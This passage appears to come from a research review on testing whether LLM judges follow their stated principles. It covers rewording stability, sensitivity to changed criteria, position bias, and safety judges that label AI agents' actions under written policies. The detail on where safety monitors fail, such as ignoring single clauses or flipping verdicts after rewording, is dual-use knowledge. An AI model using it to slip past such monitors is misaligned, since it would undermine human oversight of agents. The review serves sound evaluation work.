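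Combining the two rates into one score hides what kind of mistake a judge makes. A judge with S = 0.9 and R = 0.4 misses most changes of meaning. One with S = 0.4 and R = 0.9 has the same average, but it changes its verdict over trivial edits, and its high R is probably a result of the same instability. Chen and colleagues say the rates can't be combined because a plain average gives both broken judges 0.5. This is a little too strong, since a pass mark above 0.5 would exclude them both, and a harmonic mean gives both of them zero.

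Even together, the two rates don't show whether a judge changed its verdict correctly, because R counts any change, right or wrong. A judge that always chose the longer answer when told to choose the shorter, and the shorter when told to choose the longer, would score 1 on both. Something similar happened with the small medical judge tested by Bagaria and colleagues. When it gave different verdicts to a good answer and a bad one, it had them the wrong way round about a third of the time. This is why meaning sensitivity, as defined above, counts only correct changes.

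### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues measured S and R for judges deciding whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. If a sentence said that a method may improve performance in one river basin, an edit that changed its meaning could extend the claim to all basins or delete "may". The harmless edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

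Three people independently read all 478 pairs of original and edited sentences, without knowing which was which, and decided whether each one overreached. The researchers kept an edit only if a majority agreed with its intended effect, which left 246 edits that changed the correct verdict and 96 that didn't.

Averaged over seven judges, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges kept their verdicts after nearly all the harmless edits, but also after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed them.

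The judges gave graded scores, which the researchers turned into verdicts using a cutoff set for each judge so that S would be at least 0.90. The high S is therefore partly a result of that choice, and a looser cutoff would have raised R and lowered S. The experiment's finding is how little sensitivity remains when judges are held to that level of stability. It ranged from 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5 down to 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout. Haiku, the most sensitive judge, gave the same item the same grade on a repeat run only 41% of the time.

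The judges responded to 38% of the edits that widened what a claim covered, but to 26% of those that made it more confident. Deleting a hedge changed 21% of verdicts. If judges read principles in the same way, they may be more likely to miss a change from "should" to "must" than one that extends a rule to a new group of people. This is a guess, because the study never changed the criterion.

### One family of principles

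The same logic applies when the researcher edits the principle instead of the answers. A rewording should not change the required verdict for any pair of answers, while a change of meaning should change it for at least some pairs. For example, adding "unless it omits a safety warning" to "Choose the shorter answer" changes the required verdict only where the shorter answer omits a warning. Only those pairs can show whether the judge responds to the change in meaning. The other pairs further test whether its verdicts stay the same when they should.

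Editing the principle has an advantage over editing the answers, because the answers stay the same and so can't explain a change of verdict. Reversing the principle also guarantees that one of the two versions will disagree with the judge's default, since a principle and its reversal can't both agree with it.

For the question about boiling an egg, the judge picks the long answer by default. The table shows a family of four principles for this pair of answers and the verdicts of three invented judges.

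| Principle | Required | Follows the meaning | Keeps its default | Reacts to the word "shorter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the shorter answer | Short | Short | Long | Short |
| Pick whichever answer uses fewer words | Short | Short | Long | Long |
| Of the two answers, choose the briefer | Short | Short | Long | Long |
| Choose the longer answer | Long | Long | Long | Long |

The judge that reacts to the word "shorter" gets both the original principle and its reversal right, so a researcher who tested only those two would conclude that it follows instructions about length. Testing it on rewordings of the principle shows that it responds only to that word.

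Rewordings alone cannot distinguish a judge that follows a principle from one that already agrees with it. Suppose a judge ignores the principle and always chooses the longer answer. Given "choose the longer answer" and two rewordings of it, the judge would get all three right without using any of them, because the principle is redundant. Only the reversal, "choose the shorter answer", would show that the judge ignores the principle, because it would still choose the longer answer and be wrong under every rewording.

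### Criterion families

Uyar, in *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, tested two judges on several hundred families of this kind. Each has one base criterion, two paraphrases, and one counterfactual criterion that should reverse the winner, while the question and the two candidate answers stay fixed. Uyar reports four figures:

- *Base accuracy* is the share of families in which the judge picks the right winner under the base criterion.
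- *Whole-family accuracy* (Uyar's term is group criterion fidelity) is the share in which it gets all four versions right.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of families it got right under the base criterion in which it also gets the counterfactual right.
- *Stability* is the share of those same families in which it also gets both paraphrases right.

Sensitivity and stability count only correct verdicts, so a judge that did the opposite of what it was told would score zero on base accuracy and couldn't pass.

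The easier of the two tasks, QA-Key, supplies an answer key and asks which candidate matches it. The questions concern places and dates of birth and death, capitals and currencies, and the counterfactual replaces the key with another answer of the same type. Both judges, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, got every base version right, and they got the whole family right 98.3% and 97.2% of the time, respectively. Most judges did much worse with the swapped references of Lee and colleagues, perhaps because in QA-Key the judge only has to find the candidate that matches the key, and there always is one.

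In BioRubric, the harder task, a judge compares two short, true biographies of the same person. They mention the same occupation and differ in one other fact, such as an award or a notable work. In one family, about the writer Loretta Graziano Breuning, one biography says she worked in the field of happiness and the other says management. The base rubric gives more weight to happiness, and the counterfactual rubric gives more weight to management. The judge can't reject either biography as false, so the rubric is the only legitimate basis for choosing.

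The table gives the results for 600 BioRubric families. For comparison, the last two columns give calculated results for two hypothetical judges. One tosses a coin for each verdict, and the other ignores the rubric and always prefers the same biography, which is the base winner half the time.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Coin toss | Fixed favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
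| Whole-family accuracy | 0.498 | 0.217 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.740 | 0.429 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Stability | 0.896 | 0.775 | 0.25 | 1 |

The two judges have fairly similar base accuracy, 78% and 73%, but Qwen does more than twice as well on whole families. A developer who checked only base accuracy would miss this difference.

Uyar relies most on the gap between base accuracy and whole-family accuracy. Some of this gap arises because a family counts as right only if all four verdicts are right. A judge that was right 78.3% of the time on every version, with independent errors, would get only about 38% of families right. Qwen did better than that, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that a judge ignores the criterion.

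Comparing sensitivity with stability is more informative. A judge has to get two further verdicts right to count as stable but only one to count as sensitive, so random errors would make stability lower than sensitivity. Both judges scored higher on stability, so they went wrong mainly by failing to respond when the meaning changed. Llama's sensitivity was below that of a coin toss.

### Answer order as a cause of apparent neglect

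Uyar found that the order of the candidates explained many of the judge's failures to respond to a changed rubric, which can look like neglect. Uyar showed the judge each version of the criterion twice, swapping the order of the candidates the second time. Uyar then averaged the log probabilities that the judge assigned to each biography's label (A or B) across the two orders, and the biography with the higher average won.

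This procedure produces a winner even if the judge mostly chooses whichever biography comes first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge gives the happiness biography a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second. The management biography then gets 0.88 when first and 0.10 when second. The average natural logarithms are −1.11 for happiness and −1.22 for management, so happiness wins. But the judge chose the first biography both times, and happiness won because its probability was two percentage points higher in each position.

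On BioRubric, the order of the biographies changed Llama's choice in 94.4% of cases, and Llama picked the first biography 92% of the time. Order changed Qwen's choice in 29.2% of cases. Qwen's rate was highest, at 38.8%, on the counterfactual criteria, which are the ones used to measure sensitivity.

In a test that uses only one answer order, a judge like Llama would be very hard to distinguish from one that neglects the principle, because it returns A under both the base criterion and its reversal. Swapping the answers shows that it has no default preference between them, since it still returns A. Its low sensitivity therefore comes from something other than redundancy or neglect, and rewriting the principle is unlikely to help.

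Uyar also read through 50 BioRubric failures for each judge and labelled the cause:

| Judge | Order effect | Clear failure to follow the rubric | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 6% | 22% |

These percentages probably understate how often the judges ignored the rubric, because the labelling scheme counted a failure as an order effect whenever it showed signs of both causes. For example, if a judge tended to choose the same biography under either rubric but sometimes switched when the order changed, the table would show only the order effect.

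A better check is to look only at families where order made no difference. Qwen had 184 of these, and its whole-family accuracy on them was still 21.7 points below its base accuracy. On the rest, the gap was 31.5 points. Order therefore explains only part of Qwen's difficulty. This check is impossible for Llama because order affected 599 of its 600 families.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) suggests that a verdict carries almost no information if it depends on the order in which the answers are shown. The paper compared four judges' verdicts with reference answers. When a judge chose the same answer in both orders, its verdict matched the reference 60% to 69% of the time. When its choice changed with the order, its verdicts matched 47% to 51% of the time, which is what guessing would give. It seems reasonable to record these order-dependent verdicts as no verdict and to report how many there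 were.

### Asking the judge to be strict

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge more forcefully to apply the criterion exactly as written. Uyar ran both tasks again with a prompt of this sort. These are the BioRubric results under the standard and the strict prompt:

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 0.783 → 0.863 | 0.727 → 0.577 |
| Whole-family accuracy | 0.498 → 0.670 | 0.217 → 0.132 |
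| Sensitivity | 0.740 → 0.849 | 0.429 → 0.399 |
| Stability | 0.896 → 0.927 | 0.775 → 0.676 |
| Choice changes with order | 0.292 → 0.203 | 0.944 → 0.998 |

Qwen improved on every line but still failed a third of the families, while Llama got worse on every line. Under the strict prompt, Llama chose the first biography 99.4% of the time. Each biography came first in half the runs, so Llama chose each one almost exactly half the time.

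On QA-Key, the strict prompt brought Qwen to a perfect score. Llama's whole-family accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, while its base accuracy fell by 2 points and its choices became about twice as likely to change with the order. The gap between Llama's two accuracies therefore shrank from 2.8 points to 0.5, mostly because base accuracy fell. Llama's gap also narrowed on BioRubric, even though both accuracies got worse. It is therefore worth checking both accuracies before using the gap to compare prompts.

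The experiment doesn't show why the same sentence helped one judge and harmed the other. Qwen may have already been able to make the comparison and needed prompting to base its verdict on it, whereas Llama may have been unable to make the comparison reliably, so a more demanding prompt left it with only position to go on. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a stricter prompt makes a judge more faithful, and has to run the families again after adding one.

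### Do judges simply prefer their own beliefs?

Some cases of neglect fit the explanation that the judge overrides an instruction when it conflicts with the judge's own knowledge. The experiments with wrong answer keys suggest this explanation, but Uyar rejects it as a general one. When the QA-Key counterfactual gave the Eastern Caribbean dollar as the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, Qwen kept choosing the dobra under all four versions and in both orders. Uyar attributed 7 of Qwen's 10 failures on this task to the same cause.

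But there were only 10 such failures in 600 families. The judges did far worst on BioRubric, where both biographies are true. If belief were the main obstacle, they should have done worst on QA-Key, where the counterfactual key contradicts a fact they may well know. And a judge that chooses each biography half the time, depending on which comes first, is unlikely to be acting on a belief about either.

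This argument is convincing for Llama and less so for Qwen. A judge may still prefer one of two true statements, perhaps because that fact is better known or sounds more impressive. Such a preference would produce errors like Qwen's on the families unaffected by order. Running the biographies without a rubric would have shown Qwen's default and whether its errors followed it, but Uyar didn't do this.

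The results also don't overturn those of Lee and colleagues, whose wrong references were often absurd. GPT-4o openly rejected those references in its written reasoning. Judges may well override a criterion they consider false and also apply an acceptable one inconsistently when the two answers are close, so a low sensitivity score could reflect either behavior.

### Is the rewording only a rewording?

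Wording stability assumes that the two versions of the principle mean the same thing. If they don't, a judge that responds to the difference in meaning will score lower for it.

Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, but annotators thought the padding had changed the claim in 67% of the first batch. The model that wrote the padding had used phrases like "as is well known", which assert something new. Three revisions of its instructions failed to stop this, but a plain list of forbidden phrases worked. The annotators still disagreed so much about the lengthened sentences that the researchers dropped them from the test.

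In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five AI judges five wordings of the same instructions. They measured agreement between the wordings with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. The judges' average agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.69, depending on the task. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89, and people working from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

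That is a large loss, but two versions of an instruction can differ slightly in meaning. In one pair, the judge has to say whether a response is "understandable" or whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", and a rambling answer could be understandable without being easy to comprehend. On average, annotators gave the pairs of instructions 76 out of 100 for describing the same evaluation. Some of the judges' disagreement may therefore be a sensible response to these differences, although the same differences affected the human raters much less.

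A rule's grammar can change a judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 rules for counselling conversations in several forms, including a plain statement and an equivalent sentence with negation. Across six inexpensive judges, 11% to 15% of verdicts differed between two forms with the same meaning. One rule requires the counsellor to end with a summary. In its negated form, the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but then marked the Korean version of the negated rule as violated.

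The easiest way to reverse a principle is to add "not", but a judge may lose track of the negation. Given "do not choose the shorter answer", such a judge will choose the shorter answer, as it did under the original principle. It will seem to have ignored the reversed principle when it actually misread it. Writing "choose the longer answer" instead avoids this problem. The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, made few such mistakes. It changed its verdict between the plain and negated forms in 3.5% of the constructed Korean cases with Korean rules and in none with English rules. However, Claude wrote all the materials, which may have given Claude judges an advantage.

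A rewording may also change the order of a rubric's parts, which can affect a judge's scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, varied the order of a rubric's five score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no positional preference would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time. Paraphrases should therefore keep the rubric's original order, unless the researcher is testing the effect of order.

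### Subtracting jitter without being fooled by it

A judge that changes its verdict after a rewording might also have changed it on an exact repeat. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) ran each of 25 judges on an instruction, on the same instruction again, and on a paraphrase. The effect of rewording is the drop in agreement from the exact repeat to the paraphrase. Among judges that were consistent enough on exact repeats for the comparison to be useful, the drop averaged about 18 percentage points for scoring a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 6 points for judging whether a statement was factual, and 3 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

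Subtracting a judge's agreement across wordings from its agreement on repeats of an identical prompt can make an erratic judge look stable. On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B gave the same score 66.8% of the time across wordings and 100% of the time on an identical prompt, a difference of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly worse across wordings, at 61.6%, but it gave the same score on an identical prompt only 67.0% of the time, so its difference was just 5.4 points. It appears six times as stable as Llama, mainly because its scores already varied so much when the wording stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference for any judge whose agreement on an identical prompt is below 90% for that task.

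Their rule casts some doubt on a comparison in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, which reversed the numbers on a rating scale so that 1 meant excellent. On one dataset, Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself on 97.7% of exact repeats and kept the same judgement 80.8% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Agreement therefore fell by 16.9 points for Gemma and 4.2 for GPT-5.4. Gemma clearly reacted to the numbering, but GPT-5.4's result doesn't show how much it would have reacted if it had been steadier on exact repeats.

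In an earlier version of the *JudgeSense* test, one paraphrase accidentally swapped the meanings of the two possible replies, which inflated the apparent effect of wording for every judge. When all the judges in a test change their answers on the same version of a principle, the researcher should reread that version for errors before concluding that the judges are sensitive to wording.

### Beyond two small models

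Uyar's results come from two open models released in 2024, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, and from short texts assembled from a database. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and real principles seldom depend only on the weight of a single fact. Uyar presents the families as a controlled test of validity and doesn't claim that the failure rates would apply to judges in ordinary use.

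Llama's preference for the first position was extreme. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by only 0.2 percentage points, and the worst judge, Qwen 3 8B, by 19.2. Llama was off by about 42 points on BioRubric, but the biographies are unusually close in quality, which gives position more influence, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Frontier and reasoning models had some position bias, but generally less than small ones, so they would probably lose fewer families to it.

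The closest test on stronger models is *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), in which people compared pairs of answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time. In most of the final pairs, the better answer depends on the criterion. One answer might be more logical, while the other invents fewer details. A judge that picks the same answer under every criterion must get at least one criterion wrong on these pairs, as it must in a family with a reversed principle, and nobody has to write an artificial reversal.

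Of 25 judges, including proprietary models such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best got every criterion right on 32.8% of the open-ended questions and 53.2% of the reasoning ones. Each question has a little over three criteria, so a judge that was right about 72% of the time on each criterion would score 32.8% if its errors were independent. The judges may therefore have misapplied some criteria to the images, and the low score doesn't show that they picked one favourite and ignored the criteria. The test also has no paraphrases to measure how steady their verdicts were. To help separate misapplying criteria from ignoring them, Xiong and colleagues also count how often a judge gives different verdicts under two criteria that require different winners, even if both verdicts are wrong. A judge that rarely does so is treating the criteria as interchangeable. If its verdicts usually differ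 but many are wrong, it is responding to the criteria and misapplying them.

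## Can judges of safety policies tell a changed rule from a reworded one?

Loosening a whole safety policy changes many more of the judges' verdicts than merely rewording it does. Whether judges respond to a change in one clause is less certain.

A safety judge reads a written policy and a record of what an AI *agent* did, then labels the record "safe" or "unsafe". Agents are language models that act for a user by sending emails, editing files or running code. A safety policy has several clauses, some exceptions and often a rule for doubtful cases, so it is harder to reword faithfully than a rule like "choose the shorter answer".

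### Rewordings that people checked

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) starts with a six-clause policy. Under this policy, an agent is unsafe if, for example, it helps with fraud, shares user data without authorization, or takes a consequential action that the user did not verify. For each record, a language model that was not among the judges rewrote the policy in five ways. The table shows the effect on one clause, with some rewrites shortened.

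| Rewrite | Clause | Meant to keep the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The agent must not share private information without verified authorization | – |
| Grammar | Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified | Yes |
| Synonyms | The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent | Yes |
| Exception first | With verified authorization, sharing is acceptable; without it, sharing is a violation | Yes |
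| Weaker force | The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization | No |
| Safe behaviour first | An agent that verifies authorization before sharing acts appropriately; sharing without it suggests unsafe behaviour | No |

Three annotators compared rewrites with the original on six points: how strong the obligation is, what behaviour it covers, which exceptions apply, who has to justify the action, which verdict to give when in doubt, and how serious a risk has to be. A rewrite is *certified equivalent* only if all three annotators find all six points preserved. Of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, 97% passed on the first attempt, and the team regenerated the others until they passed. In the two kinds of rewrite meant to change the meaning, the annotators found a change 70% of the time.

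Few studies of rewording check this carefully that the meaning stays the same, but the example clauses still arguably differ. A manager can authorize a disclosure that the customer never consented to, so "consent" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "authorization". The exception-first version also explicitly allows authorized sharing, whereas the original only forbids unauthorized sharing. A judge that changes its verdict on a borderline record after one of these edits may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

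Without certification, a large effect is hard to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts for deciding whether models' answers to harmful requests were themselves harmful. Switching among three prompts with the same structure and framing but different wording changed the share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful by as much as 20.1 percentage points. Zhang didn't measure jitter, but it is an unlikely explanation, because random changes in both directions would mostly cancel out in an overall rate. Some prompts may have sounded stricter than others. One version described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", and the prompts in that series gave higher rates for most of the models. Nobody checked whether people would also have read those prompts as stricter.

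### Five judges under both kinds of change

Weng and colleagues tested four inexpensive judges on records from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge, and later added GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model. They ran the original prompt three times on each record at temperature zero and measured how often pairs of runs disagreed. The *excess* flip rate is the flip rate after a rewrite minus this disagreement rate.

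A separate test on 200 ASSEBench records replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one. Under the strict version, sharing any user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, sharing user data is unsafe if it causes significant harm or if the agent has clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient.

In the table, the columns for the rewrites show excess flips in percentage points, and the last column shows all changed verdicts.

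| Judge | Jitter | Grammar | Synonyms | Exception first | All three rewrites | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

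Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed when the policy became lenient went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected. GPT-5.6-sol responded strongly to the lenient policy and showed no excess flips after the certified rewrites.

Moving the exception to the front was the most disruptive certified rewrite for DeepSeek, at 9.1 points, and for Claude Haiku, at 6.4. The paper's headline figure is that rewrites add as much as 9.1 points, but its table has a higher one, 10.4 points for Gemini after grammar changes. When the team collected new data with the same procedure, Gemini's excess was only 2.1 points, while DeepSeek's after the exception moved was 9.5. The DeepSeek effect also appeared with a third collection of records (4.1 points) and a second base policy (7.2 points), so it is better established than the Gemini effect.

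In one DeepSeek case, an agent had republished public-health material from a website, and human annotators had labelled the record safe. DeepSeek also labelled it safe in all three runs under the original policy, and again after the grammar change, when it called the task benign. After the synonym rewrite and the exception-first rewrite, it answered "unsafe" because the agent had not verified that it was allowed to use copyrighted material. The judge had evidently applied the word "authorization" to copyright, although the clause is about private information.

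The ranking of the judges depends on the policy. With the second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini had the largest excess of the four inexpensive judges, at 6.1 points, and Claude Haiku the smallest, at 0.5. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge found stable under another policy will be stable under their own. Testing on one set of cases isn't enough either, since *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits can preserve a judge's benchmark performance and still shift its preferences in other domains.

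### Why GPT-5.4-mini needs the jitter correction

GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts after the certified rewrites, and Claude Haiku about 4.3%. But GPT-5.4-mini also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, compared with 0.7% for Claude Haiku. Subtracting these baseline rates leaves about 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 for Claude Haiku, so Claude Haiku appears more sensitive to wording despite its lower raw rate.

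Weng and colleagues say that GPT-5.4-mini would appear the most unstable model without the correction, but adding the jitter back to the pooled figures gives 8.5% for DeepSeek and 8.7% for Gemini, both slightly higher than the figure for GPT-5.4-mini.

GPT-5.4-mini's lead after the correction also comes partly from the records it judged. A larger share of them came from R-Judge, where its excess was −2.9 points. On ASSEBench alone, its excess was 3.2 points, close to the 3.6 points for both Claude Haiku and DeepSeek.

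The correction may also subtract too much. The team uses the majority verdict of the three original runs as the reference for each record, and seems to count flips against it. A new run disagrees with that majority less often than two single runs disagree with each other. For example, if a judge says "unsafe" 90% of the time on a record, two single runs will differ 18% of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority of three only about 12% of the time. The right amount to subtract would be between half of the measured jitter and all of it. For GPT-5.4-mini, the excess would then be between 1.1 and 4.5 points. For GPT-5.6-sol, it could be a little over 2 points instead of slightly below zero, which is still small.

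### Do judges respond to both changes "with comparable strength"?

In Weng and colleagues' data, the switch from strict to lenient changed 4 times as many verdicts as the certified rewrites for Gemini, 7 to 8 times as many for the other three inexpensive judges, and nearly 11 times as many for GPT-5.6-sol. These ratios include jitter, and subtracting it from both counts makes them larger. For this switch, the data don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful changes and to meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength" and can't tell the two apart.

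On the S and R profile, the judges are fairly but not perfectly stable under rewording, and they also respond to a change of meaning. An excess of several points can still matter when two agents have similar safety scores, or when a developer uses a single verdict to decide whether an agent may go ahead.

The evidence supports the claim better for small changes of meaning. Changing "must not" to "should avoid" produced an excess of 4.9 points for Claude Haiku, 6.1 for Gemini and about 1 for GPT-5.4-mini, close to each judge's result after the certified rewrites. DeepSeek's excess was −2.5 points, so it reacted less to a weaker obligation than to a moved exception. Based on these figures, you couldn't tell from the number of changed verdicts whether someone had weakened the policy or only rearranged it.

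But that may be the right behaviour. An agent that emailed a customer's bank details to a stranger acted unsafely under both "must not" and "should avoid". The softer wording should change the verdict only on borderline records, and the team didn't have people identify those. Without knowing how many there were, we can't say whether 4.9 points is too few, too many or about right.

### Expected changes and correct changes

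The same gap affects the switch from strict to lenient. A change from "unsafe" to "safe" is in the expected direction, but the new verdict may still be wrong, and some of the judges' changes look excessive.

ASSEBench gives some indication of this. According to *AgentAuditor (2025)*, the paper that introduced it, experts labelled every record and flagged the ambiguous ones. They then relabelled the ambiguous records under a strict standard and a lenient one, and left the other labels unchanged. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if its strict and lenient labels agree. A judge that changes its verdict on a clear record between the two standards must therefore disagree with the human label under one of them.

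The judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear records, compared with 34% to 78% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-5.4-mini made 88 of its 123 changes on clear records. The experts did not use the same strict and lenient policies as the judges, so these changes aren't necessarily errors. A policy that forbids sharing any data with anyone the user didn't name may well prohibit actions that the experts' strict standard allowed. Still, some judges probably overreacted to the policy's tone. To find out, people would have to label the same records under the two policies the judges received.

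The two policies differ in their instructions for uncertain cases as well as in their thresholds. The strict one tells the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one tells it to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. A judge could produce hundreds of changes in the expected direction by following these instructions alone.

### Flips on clear cases and the Policy Invariance Score

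Weng and colleagues call a flip *unreasonable* if it occurs on a clear record after a certified rewrite. By this definition, 18% of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were unreasonable, 29% of Gemini's, 31% of Claude Haiku's and 43% of DeepSeek's. Excluding the exception-first rewrites, which might draw attention to a particular obligation, the shares ranged from 15% to 34%.

These percentages are shares of the flips, which were a small share of all verdicts and include flips caused by jitter. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable, a share that random changes alone could produce. Three of the five rewrites were certified, and between half and three-quarters of each judge's ASSEBench records were clear. If flips fell on records and rewrites at random, the unreasonable share would be 30% for GPT-5.4-mini, 40% for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-sol, and 45% for Gemini.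 Only DeepSeek's actual share was higher than its expected share, by 3 points.

The excess flip rate on clear records is more informative because it subtracts jitter. Counting only replies the program could read, it was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini. So rewording changes some verdicts that should be easy, but far fewer than a reader would expect from the 43% figure.

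The team combines its results into a *Policy Invariance Score*, where 1 is best and negative results count as 0:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess + 0.3 × (1 − direction) + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

"Excess" is the excess flip rate after certified rewrites, with negative values set to zero. "Direction" is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go from "unsafe" to "safe". For GPT-5.4-mini, the calculation is 1 − 5 × (0.4 × 0.011 + 0.3 × 0.008 + 0.3 × 0.18), or about 0.70. GPT-5.6-sol gets only 0.54, although it did at least as well on the first two parts. Its whole deduction comes from the unreasonable share, which may be only jitter.

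The score has a more serious problem as a test for neglect because it includes the direction of the changes under the lenient policy but not their number. A judge that changed 1 verdict in 200, in the expected direction, would get full marks for direction. If its verdicts also stayed the same under every rewrite, it would have no unreasonable flips and would score a perfect 1, despite ignoring the policy almost completely. Weng and colleagues recommend publishing the separate results next to the score, and those results are more useful than the score for detecting neglect.

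### Whether the judge read a particular clause

The strict-to-lenient test does show that all five judges responded to something in the policy text. A judge that never read the policy would change its verdicts only through jitter, and in both directions, and none of the five behaved that way.

The test can't show that a judge read each clause, because the lenient policy loosens all six at once. A judge that ignores the clause about user data but follows the instruction for doubtful cases will still change many verdicts in the expected direction, and the user data clause could be missing from the policy without anyone noticing.

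To test whether a judge responds to a changed rule, a researcher has to change one clause and leave the others alone. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted only the rule that each unsafe case violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its thinking version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%.

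All three models mostly answered "safe" when Li and colleagues removed the entire policy. DynaGuard's verdicts therefore depended on having a policy in the prompt, but it often kept answering "unsafe" when only irrelevant rules remained. It would probably pass a test that only compared a full policy with none. The 64% for Qwen3-4B may partly reflect a tendency to answer "safe" regardless of the policy, since that model was poor at spotting violations even with the full policy.

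*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) added controls, which are cases where editing the rule doesn't change the correct verdict. It edited rules on five subjects, such as who may receive data and how long a company may keep it, and tested each with six cases whose verdict should change and six controls. Its small model gives one output for whether the action complies with the rule and another for whether it is safe. The compliance output was right under both versions of the rule in 21 of the 30 cases that should change and in all 30 controls. The safety output was right in all 30 cases that should change but in only 24 controls. All six of its errors were about keeping data for 14 days, which the rule allowed but the model still called unsafe. With only 60 cases, the rates are imprecise, but the design shows which rule the model misapplied. It also shows that a model can follow an edited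 rule in one output and miss it in another.

Larger models have trouble with single clauses too, at least when the material is visual. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models the same image under different policies, including pairs in which a change to one category's rule reverses the correct verdict. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives credit only for handling these reversals correctly, Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. Some of the failures must come from misreading the image, and each prompt contained seven policies, so the low scores aren't due only to models ignoring the changed rule. Still, they are far below the near-perfect results for direction in the strict-to-lenient test, which suggests that passing that test is weak evidence that a model can follow a change to a single clause.

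### When an unchanged verdict counts as a merit

Some researchers treat an unchanged verdict as a good sign even when the instructions have changed in substance. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that decide whether medical and scientific answers satisfy items in a rubric. They gave each judge the same cases under three prompts. The conservative prompt accepts an item as met only if the answer states it directly. The permissive prompt also accepts what the answer as a whole reasonably supports. The neutral prompt doesn't mention either rule. The researchers call the share of cases with the same verdict under all three prompts *decision-rule robustness*, and they treat a higher share as better.

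Suppose a rubric requires the answer to tell a patient to see a doctor if a fever lasts more than three days, and the answer says that a fever which won't go away needs medical attention. The requirement isn't met under the conservative rule, because the answer never mentions three days, but it arguably is under the permissive rule. A judge that returns "met" under both rules has disregarded the conservative one, yet Zhang and colleagues would count the unchanged verdict as robustness.

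If the answer explicitly mentions the three days, or doesn't mention fever, the verdict should be the same under every rule. A high share of unchanged verdicts is therefore a good sign if most of the cases are like these, but a bad one if many are like the first. A judge that ignored the rule about evidence would leave every verdict unchanged, apart from jitter. In the test by Weng and colleagues, unchanged verdicts would mean that the judge had failed to respond to a more lenient policy.

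This makes some of the study's comparisons hard to interpret. Judges that gave their verdict before their reasons had the highest decision-rule robustness in seven of eight settings. They may have been better at recognising clear cases, or they may have made less use of the rule about evidence, since they had no chance to work through it in writing before giving a verdict. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to mark the cases on which the conservative and permissive rules require different verdicts.

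## What else shows whether a principle was used?

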